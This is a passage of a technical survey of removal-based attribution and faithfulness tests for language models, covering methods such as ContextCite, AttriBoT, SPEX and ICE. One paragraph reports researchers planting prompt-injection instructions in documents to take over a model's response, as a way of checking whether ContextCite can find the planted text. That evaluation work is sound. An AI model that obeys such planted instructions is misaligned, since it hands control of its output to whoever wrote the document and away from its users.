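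Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tested several alternatives. One compares embeddings of the two responses. Another, BERTScore, matches their tokens using BERT's vectors. A third uses a model trained on sentence pairs to predict whether one response follows from the other. The researchers computed attribution scores with different measures, removed the top-scored parts of the input and checked how much the response changed. Scores based on log-probability did well regardless of how the change was measured, so the researchers recommend them when the probabilities are available. Among the measures that need only text, BERTScore came closest to the log-probability results.

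They also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners, and significantly more of them thought that BERTScore, rather than log-probability, better explained how the model had produced a summary. This is evidence only that the explanations based on BERTScore seemed more plausible to people.

### Long documents

Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence and one for the full text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, needs fewer because it deletes many sentences at once. Each run keeps or deletes every sentence with equal probability and records the log-odds of the original response. The method then fits a linear model by choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise:

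Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

Here *y*ᵢ is the log-odds in run *i*, and *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that run kept sentence *j* and 0 if not. The weight *w*ⱼ is the sentence's attribution score. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Unlike LIME, ContextCite counts every shortened copy equally, however much of the text is missing.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the penalty makes it possible if only a few sentences matter. The number of runs needed then grows only in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sentences and *k* is the number that matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on summaries and answers by Llama-3-8B and found that few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

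ContextCite was tested with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. One test removes the top one, three or five sentences and measures the fall in log-probability. The other deletes new random sets of sentences, predicts the effects by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and correlates the predictions with the actual probabilities. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, a gradient method and plain text similarity. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes a single sentence, so any advantage over it must come from the other comparisons.

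Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on responses with a known cause. They planted instructions in documents to take over the model's response, an attack called prompt injection. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the method finds a dominant cause, though most responses don't have one sentence that overrides everything else. The method was less accurate when the units were words rather than sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a statement depends on more words than sentences, and words depend more on each other than sentences do.

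Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out but make it cheaper in three ways:

- **Reusing earlier work.** In a next-token model, the internal results for a token depend only on the tokens before it. Everything before the deleted sentence can therefore be stored and reused, which made the calculation about 1.6 times faster.
- **Starting with paragraphs.** The method removes whole paragraphs first, keeps only those with the highest scores, and then scores their sentences. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping two paragraphs takes 32 runs instead of 101, and 21 of the 32 read only the two paragraphs.
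- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family reads the large model's response and supplies the scores. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several documents, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter one. With 1 billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.88.

Combining these steps made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and explaining a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. To test accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to find the sentences with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores, then checked how high the fast version ranked them. AttriBoT approximated leave-one-out well, but these results can't establish whether leave-one-out itself is faithful.

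Using a smaller model is the riskiest of the three shortcuts. A large model may have memorised a fact that a small one can get only from the document. The small model would then give a high score to the sentence containing that fact, even though the large model didn't need it. This can happen for a particular answer even when the two models' scores are highly correlated on average.

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also works from coarse to fine, scoring sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. It can score these units with leave-one-out, a version of LIME or a version of the Shapley value. The LIME version removes only a few units at a time and makes a fixed number of altered copies of the input per unit, for example ten. The Shapley version tries combinations only among a unit and its near neighbours, so it misses information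 repeated at opposite ends of a document. In all three, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

They removed up to 20 percent of the tokens in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where higher is better:

| Data and model | Leave-one-out | LIME version | PartitionSHAP | Shapley version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 14.1 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
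| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.2 | 13.5 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 28.3 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 |

XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles to summarise. PartitionSHAP is the standard method for text in the SHAP software. The LIME version beat leave-one-out every time, but by only 0.3 to 3.4 points. The largest of these models had 20 billion parameters, so the results are of historical interest and are not a guide to current systems.

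### Scores for single words

TokenSHAP scores each word of a prompt using only the text of the model's responses. It builds many shortened prompts, including every version with exactly one word missing, and has the model respond to each. A word's score is the average similarity between these responses and the original response when the prompt contains the word, minus the average when it doesn't.

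Despite the method's name, this difference, when averaged over all subsets, is the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value. The Shapley formula weights subsets by their size, whereas TokenSHAP weights them equally. Suppose a prompt has three words, and the similarity is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 0.33, but its TokenSHAP score is 0.25, because only one of the four possible prompts containing it has a similarity of 1. Horovicz and Goldshmidt rescale the scores at the end, which can correct the total but not, in general, the proportions between words.

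A more practical problem is the number of samples TokenSHAP needs. In the TokenSHAP paper's comparison with exact values, adding random prompts to the one-word deletions improved the scores only when the sample included at least 40 percent of all combinations. That means about 400 responses for ten words and more than 400,000 for twenty. For longer prompts, users can run little more than the one-word deletions, and with those alone TokenSHAP ranks the words exactly as leave-one-out does.

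Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts, expecting a good method to give those words low scores. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. But the difference was 0.017 even with random scores, where any difference should be due to chance, so this is weak evidence for the method.

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words with substitutes from RoBERTa and explain one generated token at a time. The method starts with random scores and repeats three steps:

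1. Replace a random 30 percent of the prompt's tokens with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure the fall Δ*p* in the probability of the token that the model originally wrote.
3. Add ln[(1 + Δ*p*) / (1 − Δ*p*)] to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtract it from the others.

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the replaced tokens' scores rise by 1.1 and the other tokens' scores fall by 1.1. Over many rounds, the scores of tokens that matter rise because the probability falls whenever those tokens are replaced. The method stops when it can replace the lowest-scored 70 percent of the tokens and still find the original token among the model's top three predictions.

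This took an average of 108 to 364 rounds for six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Each round runs the model twice, once for the update and once for the stopping check, and Zhao and Shan average over three random starts. Explaining a single token therefore takes roughly 650 to 2,200 runs, and explaining a 100-token response takes at least 65,000.

ReAGent did better than LIME and six attention and gradient methods in more than half of Zhao and Shan's comparisons, but its fluent substitutes may not be the reason. When Zhao and Shan drew the substitutes at random from the vocabulary instead, scores on a version of comprehensiveness improved for all six models. The comparison isn't equal, because the method took thousands of rounds with random words. However, Chen and colleagues also found that random substitutes sometimes work better than BERT's fluent ones.

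Shilpika and colleagues marginalise over the model's own predictions, which avoids a second model but takes even more computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs about a million runs. The method also needs the probability of every possible token, which is easy to get from a model on one's own computer but not through a typical online interface.

### Words that work together

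*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scores groups of words that act together, such as "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". LIME and Shapley values give each word a positive score, although the praise comes from the combination. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so Kang and colleagues assume that only a few groups matter and search for those.

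They write the model's output as a sum with one term for each group of words:

*f*(copy) = Σ ± *F*(group)

The sign is plus if the copy contains an even number of the group's words and minus otherwise. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.90 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and 0.10 when only one is present. The term for the empty group is then the average, 0.50, and the term for the pair is 0.40. The terms for the two single words are zero, so two numbers are enough to describe all four outputs.

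To find the large terms, SPEX masks words in carefully chosen patterns that sort the terms into 256 bins. Each bin reveals only the sum of its terms, but if few terms are large, most bins contain at most one of them. SPEX then shifts the patterns, which flips the sign of a large term in some runs and not in others, depending on which words belong to its group. The sequence of flips identifies the group. The patterns follow an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, so a few misleading outputs don't spoil the result. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the number of runs is roughly:

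runs = 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ *n*

This is about 38,000 for 1,000 words. It is far fewer than the number of possible groups, but too many for most everyday uses.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the recovered terms could predict the model's output on 10,000 new copies with random words masked. On long inputs, the predictions were up to 20 percent better than those from methods that score each word separately. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the top group of three matched exactly the sentences people had marked as necessary. The prediction test shares a limitation with LIME, as the model may respond oddly to copies with about half their text missing.

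Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In an altered version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading *away* from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. One could test this directly by describing the same situation without the familiar words.

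SPEX can fail if many groups matter. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), also relies on sparse interactions and aims to reduce the number of runs.

### When the model returns only text

A model that samples its words can give different responses to the same prompt. If a method deletes a word from the prompt and compares one new response with the original, the difference could come from the deletion or from chance. Measuring how the deletion changes the probability of the original response avoids this problem, but explains only that response.

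*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* describes distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which handles the variation in responses by sampling. It collects many responses to the original prompt, swaps one token for a word with a similar embedding, and collects the same number of responses to the new prompt. The token matters if responses differ more between the two prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt. The procedure repeats this for several similar words and reports an average effect and an average *p*-value. In one example, the response to a legal question depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

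An average of *p*-values is not generally a valid *p*-value, and if ordinary tests were run on 100 tokens that have no effect, about five would give *p*-values below 0.05 by chance. Replacing a word with a similar one also measures something different from removing it. Changing "hot" to "warm" may leave the response unchanged even if the model relied heavily on the idea of heat.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do nearly all the work during training. They collect prompts and responses from the model and train a second network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A third network then learns to select only the prompt sentences that fit a given response sentence. Once trained, this third network explains a response in one pass, without querying the original model.

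This is fast but only weakly linked to removal. The second network learns which sentences tend to occur together, so it may select a sentence that suits the answer even if the original model ignored it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. An optional training step comes closer to a removal test, because it runs the original model on only the selected sentences and uses the new responses for training.

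*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) scores the words in a prompt without running the language model. It adds up ready-made GloVe vectors for the words, leaves one out and measures how the sum changes. The scores are the same for every language model, so they describe the prompt and cannot explain any model's response.

The methods differ enormously in the number of runs they need. These are the numbers for a prompt of 100 units, which may be sentences or words:

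| Method | Output watched | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | Probability of the response | 101 |
| ContextCite | Probability of the response | 32 to 256 |
| MExGen, LIME version with ten copies per unit | Probability or similarity | About 1,000 |
| SPEX | Probability of the response | About 25,500 |
| Sensitivity analysis with 5 similar words and 20 responses each | Similarity of new responses | 10,020 |
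| Rezaee and colleagues' trained network | None | 0 after training |

### Repeated facts and remembered answers

If a document states a fact twice, leave-one-out gives both sentences a score near zero. AttriBoT's shortcut can make this worse when the copies are in different paragraphs. Removing either paragraph has little effect, so the method may discard both before scoring their sentences.

ContextCite copes better with two copies, because a quarter of its runs delete both. Suppose the log-odds of the response fall by *E* when every copy of a fact is missing and stay the same otherwise. With many runs and no penalty, the linear fit gives each of *m* copies this score:

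score of each copy = *E* / 2ᵐ⁻¹

Two copies get half of *E* each, which correctly adds up to *E*. Five copies get a sixteenth each, which adds up to less than a third of *E*. With 32 runs, only one on average would delete all five copies, and the penalty may then set their scores to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail in such cases. They suggest setting aside a few runs and checking whether the scores predict the results of those runs.

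A low score can also mean that the model knew the answer without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that this may confuse users when a sentence that clearly states the answer scores close to zero. The score correctly measures the sentence's causal effect, but it doesn't distinguish a fact the model remembered from one repeated in the document. Removing the whole document helps to separate the two cases, because the probability of the response should then fall sharply for a repeated fact and stay high for a remembered one.

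### Responses that build on themselves

Keeping the response fixed can also hide the influence of words in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a model that reads a biography and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, ContextCite leaves the first in place. The model can work out the age from its own earlier words, so deleting the birth year from the biography hardly changes the probability of the second sentence. This is a serious limitation for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

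Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence back through the earlier text. For each generated sentence, they score the prompt and everything the model has already written, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. They then multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt and add the paths together. Suppose the statement about age gets 0.9 of its influence from the statement about birth and 0.1 from the user's question, and the statement about birth gets 0.8 from the biography and 0.2 from the question. The biography's influence on the age is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the question's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

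In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this improved the underlying attribution methods by up to 40 percent on average. But the rescaling makes the influences of the prompt add up to one even when the model answers from memory and would have written the same thing without the document. The method also can't show that a sentence made the response less likely, because it discards negative scores.

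### Edits that break the prompt

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. If the model had said that Charlie visits San Francisco, the deleted sentence would get a high score partly because the edit created a false statement about John.

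Chat models add a further difficulty because software wraps each message in a template, with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. A method that treats the whole input as removable text may delete one of these tokens. The model might then continue the user's message instead of answering it, and the probability of the original response would fall sharply. The special token would get a very high score that doesn't explain why the model gave this answer rather than another.

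The remedy is to edit only the user's text and apply the template afterwards. MExGen lets users exclude parts of the input from scoring, such as the question or the label "Context:" before a document. An online interface that adds the template to users' messages also keeps the special tokens intact, but it can't prevent the removal of labels or formatting that users have typed into those messages.

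## How do we test an explanation, and can the tests be trusted?

Most tests of attribution scores also remove words, so they can have the same faults as the methods they evaluate. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier for which the word "a" in "It 's a masterpiece." gets a misleading score of 0.88 because deleting it breaks the grammar. If we check that score by deleting "a" again, the classifier's confidence falls by the same 0.88, so the score passes. With real classifiers, Pham and colleagues found that deletion and marginalisation each ranked first when the test removed words the same way the method did.

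Unfamiliar inputs alone can have a very large effect on a test. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in photographs with a uniform colour. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs got 0.5 percent of the altered ones right, down from 76.68 percent on the originals. A classifier trained on altered photographs got 63.53 percent right. So about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

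### Retraining on what is left

Remove-and-retrain avoids this effect. Hooker and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless numbers at the top. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless numbers had been removed.

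Remove-and-retrain tests a different model from the one that produced the explanation, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It measures whether a new model can learn to predict the label from the remaining data. If accuracy falls, the removed words were probably useful to the original model too. If it doesn't, the scores may be wrong, or other words may carry the same information.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate the second case with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a classifier relies only on "great", and an explanation correctly gives that word the highest score. After "great" is masked, a new classifier can learn the sentiment from "I really liked it". Accuracy then stays high, so the correct explanation looks poor.

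Their recursive version retrains the model and computes new scores after every 10 percent of tokens masked, so a faithful method can pick out "liked" once "great" is masked. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, the recursive test matched the result for the true ranking, while the ordinary test did worse. On real data from long patient records used to detect diabetes, gradient scores beat random ones only in the recursive test.

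Madsen and colleagues summarise the result in one number by comparing the model's average performance under random masking, masking by score, and masking everything. If these averages over the steps are 80, 65 and 50 percent respectively, masking by score has (80 − 65) / (80 − 50), or 50 percent, of the largest possible effect. Zero means it is no better than random masking. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients achieved 56.7 percent on SNLI but −27.9 percent on an artificial reasoning task. No method they tested was best for every model and task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

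Retraining also introduces an error, because the pattern of removals can reveal the label. Suppose a method marks "bad" as important in negative reviews but not in positive ones. After masking, "bad" remains only in positive reviews, and the retrained model can use it to predict a positive label. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurred the attribution maps are.

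These tests also take a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 sets of scores at five removal rates with five training runs each, so they trained 450 models for each collection of photographs. The recursive test also needs new scores for the whole dataset at every step. Madsen and colleagues considered this infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models, and they tested only attention and gradient methods. In their later work on masked fine-tuning, they kept the repeated scoring but trained the model only once.

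### Fine-tuning once, or rewriting the text

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, also train only once. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed fraction β. The removals don't depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak the label, and the same copy can test every method. To test a set of scores, they take the *s* highest-scored tokens of a text with *n* tokens, remove some of them at random, and measure how much accuracy falls. The number removed is:

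tokens removed = the smaller of α × *s* and β × *n*

Suppose a review has 100 tokens, *s* is 40, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The test then removes 10 of the top 40 tokens, not 20, because the copy was never trained on a text with more than 10 percent missing.

Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding increasing amounts of random noise to existing scores, which produced explanations with a known order of quality. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests on images, time series and text. The check assumes that the original scores are faithful, since noise cannot make useless scores worse. The cap on removals also has a drawback when words are redundant. If "great" and "wonderful" are both among the 40 tokens, a random choice of 10 removes both only about 6 percent of the time. Most of the altered reviews would still contain at least one of them, so the test would miss much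 of their joint effect.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and replaces the removed words with fluent text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* does this for next-token models. The test masks the 10 percent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps so that the text fits a different label. If the first model's prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10 percent, up to a limit of 50 percent. An attribution method is judged better if the editor needs to replace fewer tokens to change the prediction.

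The researchers counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99 percent of the original sentences. They tested an instruction-tuned version of Gemma and used leave-one-out scores to choose which tokens to alter. On SST-2, 93.3 percent of texts with mask tokens were out-of-distribution, compared with 62.6 percent with blocked attention, 32.8 percent with deletion and 1.3 to 10.9 percent with the editors. Blocked attention did worse than deletion here, although Sridhar and colleagues found that it caused less missingness bias in Llama. After Gemma was fine-tuned on SST-2, almost none of the altered texts were out-of-distribution with any operator. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuned model being insensitive to style, so the low rates don't mean that the texts had become natural.

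With the smallest editor, the instruction-following model needed an average of 40.8 percent of tokens masked with leave-one-out scores, 43.6 percent with KernelSHAP and 44.8 percent with random scores. Leave-one-out beat random scores by only four percentage points. On news topics, no method consistently beat random scores. The test gives the editor a target label, so the editor can add evidence as well as remove it. It might turn "a very good film" into "a not good film" by replacing "very", even if "very" contributed little to the original prediction. The test also needs a capable editor and takes a lot of computation for long texts.

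These tests differ in the model they use and in what they measure:

| Test | Model tested | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The original | Fall in confidence without the top-scored words |
| Remove-and-retrain | New models | How well a model can learn the label from the remaining words |
| Recursive version | New models, which also supply new scores | The same, with redundant words removed step by step |
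| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy | Fall in accuracy when some of the top-scored words are missing |
| Model-written counterfactuals | The original | Share of the text an editor must rewrite to change the prediction |

### Comparing with random words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) also tests the original model, but it measures how much the result depends on the removal operator. The test keeps the top-scored words of a text and removes the rest, then does the same with 50 random word sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats.

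They use two operators. Deletion removes the other words, and substitution, which they call retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that indicate a label. For each set of words, they calculate:

signal retained = (score for the kept words − score for an empty text) / (score for the full text − score for an empty text)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and gives an empty text 0.50. The explanation marks "gorgeous" and "seductive".

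| | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Signal retained | 0.22 / 0.28 = 79 percent | 0.11 / 0.28 = 39 percent |
| Win rate | 92 percent | 68 percent |

The model and the explanation are the same in both columns. Basu and Chakraborty call the explanation faithful under deletion and weakly faithful under substitution, although its 68 percent win rate under substitution is above the 60 percent they elsewhere require for "faithful". Even the higher win rate is modest evidence for a single sentence, because four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the explanation, which gives a *p*-value of (4 + 1) / (50 + 1), or 0.098.

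Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: SST-2, longer film reviews from IMDB, e-SNLI and news topics. They used 500 texts per task and kept the top 20 percent of tokens. They tested explanations based on attention and gradients, not removal methods, so the results concern the tests more than the methods in this report.

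The largest disagreement came from Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention scores had a win rate of 86.4 percent under deletion but 42.6 percent under substitution. The gradient scores for the same model and task hardly changed, at 83.7 and 83.4 percent. Attention therefore ranked slightly above gradients under deletion and far below them under substitution.

A win rate above 55 percent counted as positive evidence. By this measure, switching from deletion to substitution changed the conclusion about attention in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. Four conclusions became negative and one became positive. The effect also depended on text length. On the long IMDB reviews, substitution gave higher win rates than deletion for four of the seven models, possibly because deleting 80 percent of a long review damages it so badly.

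Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had a win rate below 50 percent, meaning the explanation did worse than random words. Gradient scores accounted for 14 of these. For some film reviews, they ranked "a" highest and ignored all the adjectives. But six of the 18 win rates were within three points of 50 percent. Basu and Chakraborty report a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 5.5 points for a win rate of 34.2 percent, so those six could easily be due to chance.

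Without the random sets, the bad explanations might have looked good. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from the written reasoning of ten large models. Comprehensiveness and the win rate gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was favourable. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, comprehensiveness on a sentiment task was 0.86, but the win rate was only 20 percent. Removing almost any sentences would have lowered the model's confidence about as much.

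Substitution can also produce unnatural text, such as "Gorgeous a seductive an", even when it preserves the length of the original phrase. Some substitutes may also carry information about the label despite the filter. Basu and Chakraborty found such words in 3.7 percent of the 490 texts they checked. They therefore recommend reporting both operators and treating the difference between their results as uncertainty. Agreement between the operators is better evidence than either result alone, although both can give the same wrong answer.

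Basu and Chakraborty included LIME in a smaller test on BERT. Its explanations did significantly better than random words for 11.4 percent of the SST-2 sentences and for none of the texts in four other datasets. The test was strict and judged each text separately, so LIME may still be useful on average, but a single explanation could rarely be distinguished from chance this way.

They contrast their approach with F-Fidelity, which tests how faithful an explanation would be if the model could handle altered inputs. An auditor of a deployed model needs results for the model as it is. But measurements on the original model also include its reactions to strange text, and the random sets correct for this only on average.

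### Scores on different scales

Test scores can also mislead when we compare them between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models that have four inputs, each equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1, and we know the correct explanation of each exactly. If we remove the inputs one at a time, largest weight first, the first model's output has fallen by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each step, an average of 0.75. The second's has fallen by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are correct, and the second scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs.

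Redundancy also limits the score. If a model needs only one word from each of several interchangeable pairs, even the best possible order of removal produces a slow fall. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and the highest that any order could achieve for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest possible averages are 0.50 for the first linear model and 0.35 for the second, so the correct explanation of each model now scores 1. An explanation that swaps the two most important inputs scores 0.90 for the first model and 0.77 for the second, where the mistake is more serious.

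In real classifiers, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare unnormalised scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. Finding the exact limits of the score requires trying every order of removal, about 479 million for 12 tokens, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders.

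Normalisation solves the problem of scale, but the test is still circular. The search finds the limits by masking words, so a model's odd reactions to masks affect the limits as well as the score. The explanation can still be wrong when the normalised score is 1, because that score only means that no other order does better on this test.

Comparisons between methods can also be unfair if the test keeps more text for some methods than for others. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, used a soft version of sufficiency that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and replaces the vectors of the others with zeros. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the test therefore keeps more words for a method that gives tokens high scores. On film reviews with a Llama model, it kept 80 words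 on average for random scores and 8 for a removal method called Value Zeroing. A higher test result is supposed to mean a better explanation, but random scores got 0.132 and Value Zeroing got 0.032.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target. If two tokens score 0.64 and 0.16, the test keeps 40 percent of them on average. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) raises the scores to 0.80 and 0.40 without changing their ranking, so the test keeps 60 percent. They repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 percent and measure the area under the resulting curve.

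With this correction, Value Zeroing (0.495) and ReAGent (0.459) both beat random scores (0.427) on soft sufficiency, on average for Llama. On soft comprehensiveness, both did slightly worse than random scores (0.766 and 0.761 against 0.779). ReAGent ran for at most 32 rounds, far fewer than Zhao and Shan used, which may partly explain its poor result. Most methods, including gradient methods, beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan introduced the best method on soft comprehensiveness in the same paper, so its result needs to be confirmed on tests by others. Their test still uses zero vectors, which Hase and colleagues found to be one of the more damaging operators.

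### Searching for the best test score

If a test score really measures the quality of an explanation, we could skip LIME and Shapley values and search directly for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their search builds a ranking one word at a time. At each step it tries every remaining word as the next most important and keeps the 100 partial rankings with the best scores so far. These are the results for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier:

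| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one ranking at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on both measures.

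Leave-one-out gets the best possible result on tests that delete one word at a time, so these tests require no search for the best explanation. One such test checks whether a word's score matches the effect of removing that word alone. Leave-one-out uses that effect as the score, so its correlation of 1.0 is not evidence of its quality.

The search might score well by exploiting quirks of the test. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. The search's explanations did well on most other measures. For example, removing words in their order changed the classifier's decision after 25.2 percent of the words on average, compared with 28.1 percent for LIME. They also stayed ahead when random noise was added to the rankings. But these checks also delete words and run the same classifier on what remains, so an explanation that exploits the classifier's reactions to broken text could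 pass all of them. On texts with planted evidence, which give an independent check, the search did not consistently beat existing methods. It also produces only a ranking, so it can't show how much more one word matters than another.

Zhou and Shah conclude more broadly that every definition of a good explanation can also serve as a test, and vice versa. For example, if explanations were scored by how close they are to LIME's, LIME would get the highest score. A high score therefore supports a method only if there is a separate reason to believe that the test measures what the user wants to know.

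### Agreement with people

Explanations can also be tested against human judgement, which doesn't involve removing words. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured the correlation between each explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words that people had marked. Across three models and both kinds of explanation, the correlation was never larger than 0.04 in either direction. With about 400 texts per model, they could not rule out correlations below about 0.14.

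This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and means that overlap with human marks is a poor substitute for a faithfulness test. But it doesn't show that the win rate measures faithfulness well. A very noisy test would also show no correlation, and the win rate for a single text uses only 50 random sets.

Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations instead by whether they are useful in practice, for example by helping developers find a false pattern that a model has learned or helping an auditor detect unfair treatment. They note that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help in these ways. Success would be a good reason to use a method, but it would not prove that the method is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined highlighting system showed.

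## How do removal methods compare with gradient methods?

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the token vectors. They sometimes agree with removal methods, as they did in Feng and colleagues' input reduction, but the two can also disagree completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one gradient method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while another gradient method and LIME both gave it the lowest.

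### A gradient as an estimate of removal

Let *f*(*x*) be the output we want to explain, *x*ᵢ the vector of token *i*, and *g*ᵢ the gradient of *f* with respect to *x*ᵢ. If we add a small list of numbers *d* to the vector, the output changes by about *g*ᵢ · *d*, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Setting the vector to zero is the same as adding −*x*ᵢ, so:

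*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ = 0) ≈ *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ

Gradient-times-input estimates the leave-one-out score obtained by replacing a token's vector with the zero vector. The estimate is exact if the model's output is a linear function of that vector, but it can be far off if the output curves between the real vector and zero.

Many studies use the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the input. The score then depends on how they reduce the gradient's list of numbers to one. Suppose a token has the vector (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4):

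| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 | 0.20 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.50 |
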